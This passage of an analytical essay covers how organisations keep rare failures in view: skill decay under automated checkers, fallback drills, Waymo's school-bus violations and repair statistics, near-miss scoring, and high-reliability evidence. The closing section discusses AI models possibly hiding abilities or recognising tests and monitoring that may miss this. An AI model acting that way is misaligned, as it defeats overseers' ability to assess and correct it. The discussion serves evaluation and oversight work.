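Their own model tries to answer that. An organisation has people who look for a certain kind of error, with help from an automated checker that may stop working. The model measures the evidence available to them by the square of d′, the sensitivity measure from research on rare targets. Independent sources of evidence add up:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker.

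In the model, the baseline is what untrained people could see, and its value is 0.25. Human skill shrinks unless people practise or train. An organisation with 2.46 units of skill loses about 0.37 units in one period of unspecified length. Practice and training add skill for the next period, but cost money.

When the checker is good, extra human skill makes little difference to everyday results. Consider people with 0.48 units of skill who wrongly flag 5 percent of sound cases. With a weak checker, which adds 2.25 to d′², one more unit of skill raises the share of errors they catch from 53 to 64 percent. With a strong checker, which adds 16, the share rises only from 99.3 to 99.5 percent. If the checker is down, the same extra unit raises the share from about 21 to 37 percent, but a manager looking at everyday results would never see this benefit.

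Gan and Gan then calculate how much practice an organisation would pay for if it wanted to minimise its total cost, including all the harm from missed errors. These numbers are illustrations from a simulation, not measurements from any workplace:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
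| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the model, the organisation with the best checker knows that skill fades and chooses to let it fade because interruptions are uncommon. Averaged over a long history, it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest checker. But during interruptions it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent. An organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm from its errors retains even less skill. With the intermediate checker, it catches 23 percent of errors when an interruption begins, rather than 50 percent. Many insurers are in this position, because wrongly refused customers bear most of the loss.

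The model also estimates the cost of requiring the organisation to always be able to catch at least half of all errors without its checker. The requirement adds nothing to the cost with the two weaker checkers, since the organisation would keep that much skill anyway. With the best checker, it raises the cost per period from 0.701 to 0.807, or about 15 percent. That is still far below the cost of 1.203 with the intermediate checker, so in this example the organisation should buy the best checker and spend part of the saving on practice.

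An organisation can also accept more false alarms during an interruption. If people flag 20 percent of sound cases instead of 5 percent, detection at the start rises from 21.5 to 50.6 percent with no extra skill. This is useful where a false alarm means only a delay.

Training that begins after the checker fails comes too late for the first decisions. If skill shrinks by 10 percent a period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, an organisation that needs one unit of skill throughout must start with

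1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37 units.

This arithmetic is the most dependable part of the paper because it doesn't require guesses about how managers behave. The other results depend on the chosen costs and on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that errors are no more common during an interruption than at other times, but the same software update might both disable the checker and cause errors. The second is that people and checkers miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, their evidence can't simply be added together. The model also covers only checker failures that somebody has recognised. Gan and Gan propose testing its predictions by introducing a checker to different teams in random order and repeatedly measuring how well the teams detect errors without it.

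### Setting and testing fallback capacity

An office should plan its staffing around a particular event, such as the claims system stopping for two weeks. The insurance office receives 400 claims each working day. Four handlers who each settle ten ordinary claims a day can deal with only 40, so the office has to decide which claims can't wait. Suppose 20 a day come from people who can't live in their homes, and each takes 90 minutes. That is 30 hours of work, and four people have 32 hours between them. If a storm doubles the number of these urgent claims, the office needs eight people. The other customers should get a letter saying when the office realistically expects to handle their claims.

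The 90-minute figure should come from records of difficult claims on busy days, because a yearly average includes quiet weeks when handlers had time to ring a colleague for advice.

The office then has to find the other four people and keep them available. They might be former handlers who now work elsewhere in the company, or staff from an outside firm whose contract specifies how soon they will arrive. The office should also allow for losses. If it loses 5 percent of its qualified people a month and a new handler takes six months to train, it needs 8 / 0.95⁵, or about 10.3, at the start to have eight throughout. It therefore needs a list of eleven people, and somebody has to ring them twice a year to check that they would still come.

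The office should also decide what happens to a claim when nobody is free to look at it. The software must not refuse it by default. The duty manager should call in the reserve, without first asking for a budget, once a written threshold is reached, such as 50 urgent claims waiting or any urgent claim unopened after a day. Waymo's later withdrawals from freeways show that a company can restrict its service within a day, but a blackout leaves only minutes to act, so the person on duty needs the authority in advance.

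The office should next test staff skill with the software off. Since people miss more errors when errors are rare, it should measure detection with seeded cases as well as in ordinary work. A set of 100 faulty and 100 sound claims, all new to the staff, estimates d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. This is precise enough to show that the team is far below its target, but not that it has slipped slightly since last quarter. The office should score the software on the same claims, because a fall in its score may reveal a silent failure before anyone reports one.

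The reactor rules are a good model for practice. Each handler could spend one day a fortnight, a tenth of their time, deciding ordinary claims without the system. They could also take the unaided test once a year and work under supervision for a while after a long absence. If managers find the practice days too expensive, they can reduce them and see whether test scores fall. They should record the days handlers actually practised, since the FAA's auditors found that encouragement alone leaves no evidence of practice.

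Finally, the office should run drills in which it switches the system off without telling the handlers when. The first drill should be an exception, announced in advance and run on a quiet morning, with someone ready to end it if customers begin to suffer. Later drills can be less convenient. The office might leave the system on but make it give wrong answers, or send the most experienced handler home. The people running the drill should record how long staff take to notice the fault, when the reserve arrives, the longest wait for an urgent claim, and how many seeded errors get through.

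A drill should include outsiders who depend on the office, because they see failures that its own staff do not. Someone could ring the emergency number as a customer would and time the wait. San Francisco's dispatchers could have tested Waymo's emergency line this way after June 2025. A paper co-written by the law professor Matthew Wansley, quoted in Smart Cities Dive, argues that regulators should make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies rather than wait for a real one to find out whether they can cope.

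The office should repeat the drill whenever it loses experienced staff or takes on more business. If it fails the drill and can't find more staff, it has to reduce the work that depends on them. A robotaxi company, for example, has to limit the vehicles it runs to the number its assistants have shown they can support when traffic lights are out.

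## Learning from a single failure and checking that the repair holds

An organisation that finds a new kind of rare failure usually has only one or two examples to learn from. It has to guess what other situations the same cause could affect, and after a repair it has to decide whether a few weeks without a recurrence show that the repair worked. Waymo faced both problems with school buses, and regulators have published much of the record.

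### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop when a school bus picking up or dropping off students flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side. They must stay stopped until the bus has finished.

Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could now treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and make the car drive off while the stop arm was still out. The features hadn't caused this problem before the predictions changed, so testing the features or the predictions alone might not have revealed the fault.

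Waymo's own monitoring found the first known event, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. Video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus the same day, and the footage led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that earlier incidents were likely in a fleet covering about two million miles a week.

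The Atlanta case also prompted Austin's school district to review recordings from the cameras on its buses. Its drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the recordings showed 12 violations by late October and 19 by 20 November. The district dated the first violation to the opening week of school in August, before most cars had the new release, so the fault in the recall report may not explain every case. Waymo's report links 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November.

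Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. The company installed a repair between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall on 10 December. On 20 November the district complained in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025) that five violations had followed Waymo's assurance of 5 November that updates were in place. These violations are limited evidence against the repair, because the latest happened on 14 November, three days before installation finished, and some or all of the cars may still have had the old software. The district also demanded that Waymo stop driving while children travel to and from school. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused.

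A violation on 1 December is harder to excuse because the bus had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute when the car passed, as the district's police chief said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. There were two or three more violations after the test, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

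On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus before any other vehicle did. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other cars, presumably with people driving, also passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November repair could not have prevented this failure, because the software referred a doubtful case to a person, who answered wrongly. The wording of the question may have contributed to the error, since "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

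On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* into Waymo's vehicles to determine whether an earlier recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not published the total. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The agency has not yet decided whether the repair was adequate.

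Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. Austin's school district mailed more than 6,700 citations in the first few months of the school year, of which Waymo's 19 were a tiny share. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school buses* reports Waymo's claim that its cars did better than people after the November updates. That may be true, but checking it requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars and the human drivers each met. The district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, told the Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket. A fleet that shares its software can do better, because one ticket can lead to a correction in every car, but every car can repeat the mistake until the company makes that correction.

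### How long a repair has to stay clean

Twelve citations in about 50 days is a rate of 0.24 a day. If the repair changed nothing and citations occur independently, the chance of t days without one is

e^(−0.24 × t).

For a week this is e^(−1.68), or about 19 percent, so a useless repair would still have a clean first week almost one time in five. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes 3/0.24, or about 12.5 clean days. (The 3 comes from the same logarithm as in the rule of three.)

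Twelve and a half clean days are evidence only that the repair did something. A company that wants to claim more has to wait longer:

| Claim | Rate to rule out, per day | Clean days needed |
|---|---|---|
| Some improvement | 0.24 | 12.5 |
| Violations at least halved | 0.12 | 25 |
| Violations cut by at least 90 percent | 0.024 | 125 |
| Violations cut by at least 99 percent | 0.0024 | 1,250 |

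The original rate is also uncertain, because it comes from only 12 events. If nothing changed, each citation was equally likely to fall on any of the 50 + t days, where t is the number of days since the first 50. The chance that all 12 fell in the first 50 days is then (50/(50 + t))¹², which falls to 5 percent when t is about 14 days rather than 12.5. The correction is small for 12 events but much larger for very few. With three citations in the first 50 days, the wait would be 86 days, and with one it would be 950. Waiting is therefore an impractical way to test a repair after a single failure.

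Holidays lengthen the wait as well. Buses collect children only on school days, and the 50 days contained about 37 weekdays, so the rate was about 0.32 violations per school day. Waymo finished installing the repair on Monday 17 November. If Austin's schools closed for the whole of Thanksgiving week, only four school days passed between then and the next violation, on 1 December. A manager who counted 13 calendar days without a violation by the end of November would have calculated about a 4 percent chance of seeing none if the repair were useless. Counting only school days raises that chance to 27 percent.

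The number of stopped school buses the cars meet is a better unit than the school day, because it rises as the fleet grows and falls if the company keeps its cars away from schools. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered such a bus. An insurer can likewise count claims of the affected kind instead of weeks.

Incomplete detection also lengthens the wait. If citations recorded only 60 percent of violations, the true rate was 0.4 a day, and complete detection would have required 7.5 clean days instead of 12.5. The calculated wait will be too short if detection gets worse after the repair, for example because the district falls behind in reviewing its recordings. If the share detected halves, the wait doubles. A week should therefore count as clean only after staff have finished checking it.

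The later record from Austin is ambiguous at first and then encouraging. The district's count rose from 19 in mid-November to 24 in mid-January, so there were five violations in roughly 25 school days, compared with 19 in the previous 60 or so. The old rate would have produced about eight, and even if the rate had not changed, a drop this large would happen by chance about one time in four. Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March is much stronger evidence. About 100 school days without a violation would rule out any rate above 0.03 a day, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025, if the cameras and reviewers kept working as before. But a car can commit a violation without receiving a citation, as happened with the first known event. Later changes may also have contributed more to the improvement than the November repair did.

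### Learning from events that almost happened

When history provides too few events to learn from, *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) suggests recording more details of each one and asking people with different roles and interests to interpret it. The paper also suggests considering events that did not occur. These include *near-histories*, which almost happened, and *hypothetical histories*, which might have happened under different conditions. They are useful because any actual outcome is one draw from a range of possible outcomes, and the others may reveal more about the danger.

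In one of Austin's recordings, a student crosses in front of a Waymo car, which then drives past a bus while the student is still in the road. In the near-history, the car hits the student. In one hypothetical history, the student drops a phone and turns back for it, and in another, it is dark and a second child is following. An engineer could run a test based on each of these.

March, Sproull and Tamuz also saw weaknesses in this method. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them. People can choose the interpretation they prefer, which is how near-miss bias arises. A group may also agree on a story that is wrong.

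An incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows why near-histories are worth studying. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve there stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor system. A rising water level in one part of the system misled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes they realised what had happened and shut another valve to stop the leak. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power and suffered no damage. Engineers at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that operators elsewhere might make the same mistake, but the company did not send its customers new instructions in time. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators again cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted.

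The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its *accident sequence precursor* programme in 1979 to find such events and score them. Analysts start with a model of the plant that lists the combinations of failures that would damage the core and the probability of each failure. They set the probability to 1 for everything that failed in the real event, and keep the ordinary probability for everything that worked, since it might fail next time. The result is the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that an event like this one would damage the core.

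In August 2020 a windstorm cut off the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa from the electricity grid. Its diesel generators started and kept the cooling systems running, so nothing happened to the core. The NRC scored the event at about 0.0008, or one chance in 1,250. The full calculation covers many combinations of failures, but a simplified version with invented inputs shows how it works:

| Step | What happened | Probability used |
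|---|---|---|
| Grid power fails | It failed | 1 |
| All diesel generators fail | They worked | 0.01 |
| Remaining cooling fails before power returns | Nobody needed it | 0.08 |

Multiplying these gives 1 × 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.0008. The second probability has to include causes that could stop all the generators at once, such as contaminated fuel. If each of two generators had a 2 percent chance of failing and the analyst assumed they failed independently, that probability would be 0.0004 instead of 0.01, and the score would be 25 times too low.

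The NRC counts an event as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least one in a thousand. The scores are good for ranking events that all ended harmlessly. They are less reliable as absolute probabilities, because the model includes only the failures that somebody thought of, and a surprising event may be evidence that the model is wrong.

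An insurance office can use the same method with rougher numbers. Suppose a handler happens to notice a wrong refusal worth £3,000 before the letter goes out. The refusal happened, so its probability is 1. The office estimates that another handler would have missed it 70 percent of the time, and that 95 percent of customers would not have appealed successfully. The near miss scores 0.7 × 0.95 × £3,000, or about £2,000, although it cost nothing. An actual overpayment of £5 scores £5, so an office with time for only one investigation should choose the near miss.

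### The flight plan that stopped British air traffic

NATS runs most of Britain's air traffic control. On the morning of 28 August 2023, a public holiday, it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included two places with the code DVL, Devils Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. NATS's software had to extract the part of the route that crossed British airspace. When it looked for the point where the aircraft would leave that airspace, it picked Devils Lake instead of Deauville, which meant the flight would leave before it entered. The software could not resolve the contradiction, so it shut down to avoid giving controllers wrong information.

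A backup then took over and received the same plan. It ran the same software, so it shut down too. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds. NATS had four hours of flight data stored. After that, staff had to enter plans by hand, at a small fraction of the usual rate. The failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers.

Stopping visibly is better than silently sending wrong data, and Bainbridge recommended it. But the software stopped for every flight when it needed to hand only one back to staff. The backup protected NATS against a broken computer but not against a flaw in the software. An organisation that needs protection against both should make the backup work differently from the main system, or at least hold back the last input before the backup starts.

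In its final report, published in November 2024, an independent panel chaired by Jeff Halliwell found that the engineer with the skills to restart the system was on call at home. Remote attempts failed, and getting the engineer to the site took about an hour and a half. NATS did not ask the software's manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure, although the manufacturer then found the cause fairly quickly. The panel criticised both the arrangements for remote support and the slow escalation. An organisation can avoid slow escalation with a written time limit, such as calling the manufacturer after 30 minutes without a diagnosis, whether or not the engineers feel close to an answer.

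NATS pointed out that the system had processed more than 15 million flight plans before this one. But it had been running for only about five years, so it had caused one national shutdown in that time, even if one failure in 15 million plans sounds negligible. Because this rate is estimated from a single event, the true rate could be almost one a year.

A similar failure had happened in December 2014, when a different NATS system exceeded a hidden limit in its code and shut down. Its standby ran the same software and shut down too. The two bugs were unrelated, so searching other systems for the 2014 bug would not have found the 2023 one. It would have been more useful to search for other backups that ran the same software as their main system.

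### From one failure to a closed case

The office should first preserve the evidence, because restarting or updating a system can destroy it. For a wrongly refused claim, it should save the original documents, the software version, the system's confidence score, and what the handler saw on the screen. NHTSA's request to Waymo is a good model. The agency asked for video from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after each possible violation, recordings of any help from a remote assistant, and an account of how Waymo first learned of the event. An organisation can use such an account to see which of its detectors work.

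Next, staff should ask which other cases share the cause. Suppose the system refused a widow's claim because the name on her bank account did not match her late husband's name on the policy. People who changed their names after marrying could have the same problem, as could executors and carers who manage someone else's money. The office can search its closed claims for refusals in which the names differed, and it should pay the ones it finds without waiting for complaints. Staff should also look for a more general cause. In this example, the system may treat missing information as a reason to refuse, which could affect claims in which all the names match.

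The repair should depend as little as possible on people remembering something. Blocking automatic refusals when names differ is a stronger repair than asking reviewers to look out for mismatches. Organisations often choose the weaker kind. In 2017 Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues published a review of 302 investigations of harmful events at an American hospital over eight years. Training was the most common proposed solution, followed closely by changes to a process. The same types of event kept happening despite repeated investigations.

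Testing the repair means running it on variants as well as on the original case. The office could construct 300 claims with different causes of mismatch, such as a misspelling, a double-barrelled surname or a joint account, and include some fraudulent ones that the system should still stop. If the system handles all 300 correctly, its error rate on claims like these is probably below 1 percent. The office can run these tests in an afternoon. Without them, an office that wrongly refused two such claims a month would need about 15 months without a failure to show a 90 percent improvement. But the tests cover only the variants that somebody thought of. Waymo spent four hours with seven stationary buses in a parking lot and evidently missed something that happens on the road.

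After the release, somebody outside the repair team should watch for the fault using a check the team does not control, such as a random audit of refusals in which the names differ, or the ombudsman's list of complaints. The office should work out in advance how many cases without the fault it needs before closing the file.

If the failure happens again, the office should reopen the old file instead of starting a new one. It should group failures by harm as well as by cause. The remote assistant's mistake in January had a different cause from the software fault in September, so an engineer could reasonably treat it as a new problem. But in both cases a car passed a bus while children were boarding, which to a parent at the bus stop was the same problem. Grouping by harm would prompt the company to ask why it had fixed one cause of that outcome and not another.

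### Keeping track of corrections

American nuclear plants must keep a *corrective action programme*, a formal record of every problem and what the plant did about it. For significant problems, federal rules require the plant to find the cause and prevent a repetition. Such a record can still become a list of symptoms. At Davis-Besse, the filters on a radiation monitor began clogging with rust and boric acid. Workers kept changing them, sometimes every other day by 1999, but did not establish where the rust was coming from. In March 2002 workers found that leaking coolant had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold the pressure. The NRC scored this at about 0.006, more than seven times the later score for Duane Arnold.

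An office's record should show how often staff have applied the same temporary fix, and after the third use they should look for the cause. Each entry needs a named owner, a deadline, and a description of the evidence needed to close it. Someone other than the owner should check that evidence and close the entry. Managers should watch the age of the oldest serious entry more closely than the number of open ones, because staff can reduce the number by closing easy cases.

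Outside complaints and penalties have to reach the same record. In a large company, the people who pay fines may never speak to the people who can repair the fault. Pickford told the Texas Tribune that Waymo must have known about its cars' violations because it had paid each ticket on time, but payment alone does not prove that an engineer saw the tickets. An insurer has the same problem if its complaints department can compensate a customer without telling anyone why the system refused the claim.

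### How organisations forget

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit and reported in 2010 that they learned more from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. In 2015, Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler reported that drug companies paid more attention to safety after a serious error and made fewer errors, but then turned their attention back to developing new products, and errors increased again. Both studies are observational, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the results, but the cycle among the drug companies closely resembles stretch.

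Nobody has a dependable figure for how fast organisations forget. Linda Argote and colleagues estimated in 1990 that American shipyards in the Second World War lost about 25 percent of their know-how each month, which would leave about 3 percent after a year. Peter Thompson re-examined the shipyards with better data in 2007 and put the loss nearer 5 percent a month, which would leave about half. Both studies measured how efficiently yards built ships, and knowledge of how to prevent a rare failure may fade at a different rate because people so rarely use it.

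The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, who spent years investigating industrial accidents, argued that organisations have no memory and only people do. When those people leave, a safety rule may stay in place after the reason for it is forgotten, and a new manager may then remove it because it looks pointless. Kletz recommended writing the reason beside the rule, with a short account of the accident that led to it. In the insurance office, the block on automatic refusals when names differ should carry a note about the widow's claim, and anyone who wants to remove the block should first have to read the note and record why the danger no longer applies.

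To preserve what it learned from a fault, an office can keep the claim that revealed it as a permanent software test and run it, with its variants, on every new release. The office should not install a release that fails, even if nobody who worked on the original repair is still there. The people who would have to catch such a claim need testing on it too. The office can put a disguised version among the seeded cases once a year, and give new handlers a few of its worst closed cases to decide before showing them what went wrong.

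## Judging whether an organisation keeps rare failures in view

Regulators, directors and large customers sometimes have to judge whether an office keeps rare failures in view. A low count of reported failures may only mean that nobody is looking, so they have to examine the office's practices. Many of the best-known practices come from high-reliability organisations, but the evidence that these practices prevent failures is weaker than their reputation suggests.

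### How good the evidence is

The Berkeley researchers mainly spent time in the organisations they studied, watching people work, interviewing staff of every rank and handing out questionnaires. This is a good way to learn how people do a difficult job, but it cannot show which of their habits prevent accidents, because the researchers had no matching group of organisations that had failed.

Suppose 100 organisations are equally careless, and each has a 5 percent chance of a serious accident every year. After ten years, about 60 of them will have had none (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60). A researcher who visits three of the 60 will find habits they share and may credit those habits with the clean record. But if 80 percent of all organisations have a certain habit, all three will have it by chance about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Luck is unlikely to explain the record of a quarter of a million carrier landings,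 but that record does not show which habits produced it.

Hospitals provide more evidence, because many have counted serious errors before and after adopting high-reliability programmes. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio reported in 2013 that its rate of serious safety events had fallen from 1.15 to 0.19 per 10,000 patient-days. In 2012, Cincinnati Children's had reported a fall from 0.9 to 0.3. Neither hospital reported a comparison group. Cincinnati introduced error-prevention training, a new way of investigating causes and several other changes at about the same time, so nobody can tell which of them helped. Nationwide also reported a fall in a broader count of preventable harm, from 150 events in its worst quarter to 71 in a later one. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because a quarter that follows a peak is usually better.

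Reviews of the research find the same weaknesses. In 2013 Sallie Weaver and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of attempts to improve safety culture in hospitals. Twenty-nine reported some improvement, but most only compared results before and after the intervention. In a 2019 review for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, Stephanie Veazie and colleagues found that high-reliability programmes seemed to reduce serious events when they combined several measures and ran for at least two years. But the reviewers rated the evidence as weak, because each programme had been evaluated only once, in a study of fair or poor quality.

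Studies with comparison groups are less encouraging. In an English programme to prevent infections from tubes in patients' veins, the infection rate in adult intensive care units fell by 60 percent, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 days of use. But Julian Bion and colleagues found that the fall did not speed up after staff received the programme's training. Amirta Benning and colleagues compared nine English hospitals in a broad safety programme with nine similar hospitals outside it. Care improved in both groups, and the programme made little detectable difference. They noted that they might have reached a different conclusion without the second group.

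The best positive result is for team training, which teaches surgical staff to hold briefings and to speak up whatever their rank. In 2010 Julia Neily and colleagues reported that surgical deaths fell by 18 percent a year at 74 veterans' hospitals that had completed the training, and by 7 percent at 34 that had not. The study did not assign hospitals to training at random, so better-run ones may have trained first.

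An assessor can therefore give some credit for a specific practice such as a briefing before surgery, but very little for having a "high-reliability programme". Kroll and colleagues cite the sociologist Susan Silbey, who similarly objects to engineers treating culture as something they can install, like an operating system.

### Can good habits prevent accidents at all?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a system with two properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. The first is *interactive complexity*, which means that failures in separate parts can combine in ways that nobody planned for or can quickly understand. The second is *tight coupling*, which means that each step follows the last so fast that people have little chance to intervene. Perrow doubted that an organisation could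 both let people on the spot improvise, as complexity requires, and have them follow central orders exactly, as tight coupling requires.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The armed forces had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, so they were a favourable case for high-reliability theory, but Sagan found a long series of near disasters. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Someone had loaded a test tape simulating such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators mistook the test, in effect a seeded case, for a real launch. Sagan concluded that safeguards can themselves cause accidents, and that organisations hide much of the evidence they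 need to learn from.

Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, of the Berkeley group, replied in 1994 that they had set out to describe how some organisations perform so well, and had never claimed that good organisations could not fail. The group answered Perrow's dilemma with the example of carrier crews, who follow rank in routine work but defer to whoever knows most about the problem when the pace rises. This shows that an organisation can switch between the two styles, but not that it will always do so in time.

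In 2009 Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, and three colleagues criticised both sides for confusing reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a reliable component can still cause a disaster. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software treated the jolt of the unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines, as it was programmed to do. Leveson and her colleagues also doubted that the Berkeley cases refuted Perrow, because air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, which loosens the coupling. But they disagreed with Perrow that complexity makes accidents inevitable, and argued that engineers have better tools than adding backups.

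Kroll and colleagues agree with Leveson. They accept that an extra control can create new risk by adding complexity, but think it helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking that the model is accurate. Removing the hazard is better still. For example, an office can eliminate automatic wrong refusals by never letting software refuse a claim, whereas adding a second program to check the first introduces another program that can fail.

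An assessor who agrees with Perrow should ask how far a failure can spread before somebody can stop it. If it can spread too far, the assessor should advise splitting the system up or not running it, even if the staff are excellent. High-reliability research suggests watching people work on an ordinary day. Leveson's approach is to list the losses the organisation wants to prevent, find the control that is supposed to prevent each one, and check that it still works. The last two approaches are usually more useful for an insurance office, because one wrong refusal does not cause another. Perrow's question matters when a single software update applies to every claim at once.

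### Checks for the five principles

Almost any organisation can say that it follows the five principles. An assessor needs evidence that is harder to produce on request:

| Principle | Record to ask for | Test to run | Sign that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | The oldest open corrective action, and who found each of the last ten failures | Look in the office's own records for five failures that an ombudsman found | Outsiders found all the serious failures |
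| Reluctance to simplify | Failures whose recorded cause changed after investigation | Have two people sort the same 20 failures separately | Most failures carry a label such as "user error" |
| Sensitivity to operations | Managers' notes from time spent with handlers | Ask the director and the handlers separately how the system most often goes wrong | The director knows only the monthly figures |
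| Commitment to resilience | The outcome of the last unannounced fallback drill | Ring the reserve staff on a Saturday | Every drill went perfectly |
| Deference to expertise | The last time a junior employee stopped the system, and what happened to that person | Ask a junior handler to stop a test copy | The handler needs a manager's password |

The assessor should choose the examples. Suppose an office has closed 40 corrective actions, four of them without evidence that the repair worked. An assessor who picks ten at random has a 70 percent chance of including at least one of the four. That chance is probably close to zero if the office picks the ten.

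Some of these records need interpretation. An old corrective action may be difficult to complete, so the assessor should ask what protects customers in the meantime. An office whose oldest open action dates from last week may be closing them too soon. If no junior employee has ever stopped the system, perhaps nobody needed to. The assessor can check by counting the occasions when someone should have. Suppose there were twelve last year. If staff had a one in four chance of stopping the system each time, the chance of no stops at all would be 0.75¹², or about 3 percent, so their actual willingness to stop it is probably lower.

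When someone did stop the system, the assessor should find out what happened next, and above all whether managers had agreed beforehand to act on such a concern or argued about it afresh. Kroll and colleagues point out that being allowed to raise a concern is different from preventing the harm. Appointing an official critic doesn't ensure that objections are acted on either. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues in which assigning someone to play devil's advocate had limited effect because the others knew the dissent was not genuine. An assessor can ask a company's official critic to name a decision that changed because of an objection, and if the critic can't, the role is probably for appearance.

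Asking about the last system the organisation withdrew also helps. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that organisations treat withdrawal as the end of the problem, although wrong decisions, corrupted records and lost skills remain. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm on childcare benefit claims from 2013 to 2019, and a parliamentary committee found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. In 2021, after the authority had stopped using the algorithm, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. For an insurer, the record to request is a list of every claim the old system decided, showing which ones staff have since reviewed.

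Nobody has tested whether offices that pass these checks have fewer silent failures. The assessor should therefore give more weight to direct measurements, such as the share of seeded cases that reviewers catch, and personally audit some closed claims.

### What an outside assessor can see

People work differently when an inspector is present. In 2017 Michael Barnett and colleagues compared patients admitted to US hospitals during unannounced inspections with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. The share who died within 30 days was 7.03 percent for those admitted during inspections and 7.21 percent for the others. The difference is small, but it suggests that inspectors do not see an ordinary week even on a surprise visit. Records made before they arrived are better evidence of how an organisation usually works.

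Assessing an AI developer is harder, because the assessor may not know what a dangerous failure would look like. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. One danger is *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that this risk is low and divides the argument into separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. It also lists ways the company could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

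METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

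These judgements are consistent, as a simple calculation shows. Let p be the chance, before testing, that a model has a serious hidden problem, and d the chance that the tests would reveal it. If the tests never raise false alarms, the chance of a problem after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 10 percent. If the tests would catch a problem 90 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance of a problem to 1.1 percent. If they would catch it only 30 percent of the time, the chance is still 7.2 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why an assessor who doubts the tests has to look for reassurance elsewhere. The assessor can reasonably take reassurance from a model's limited ability, but only until a more capable model arrives.

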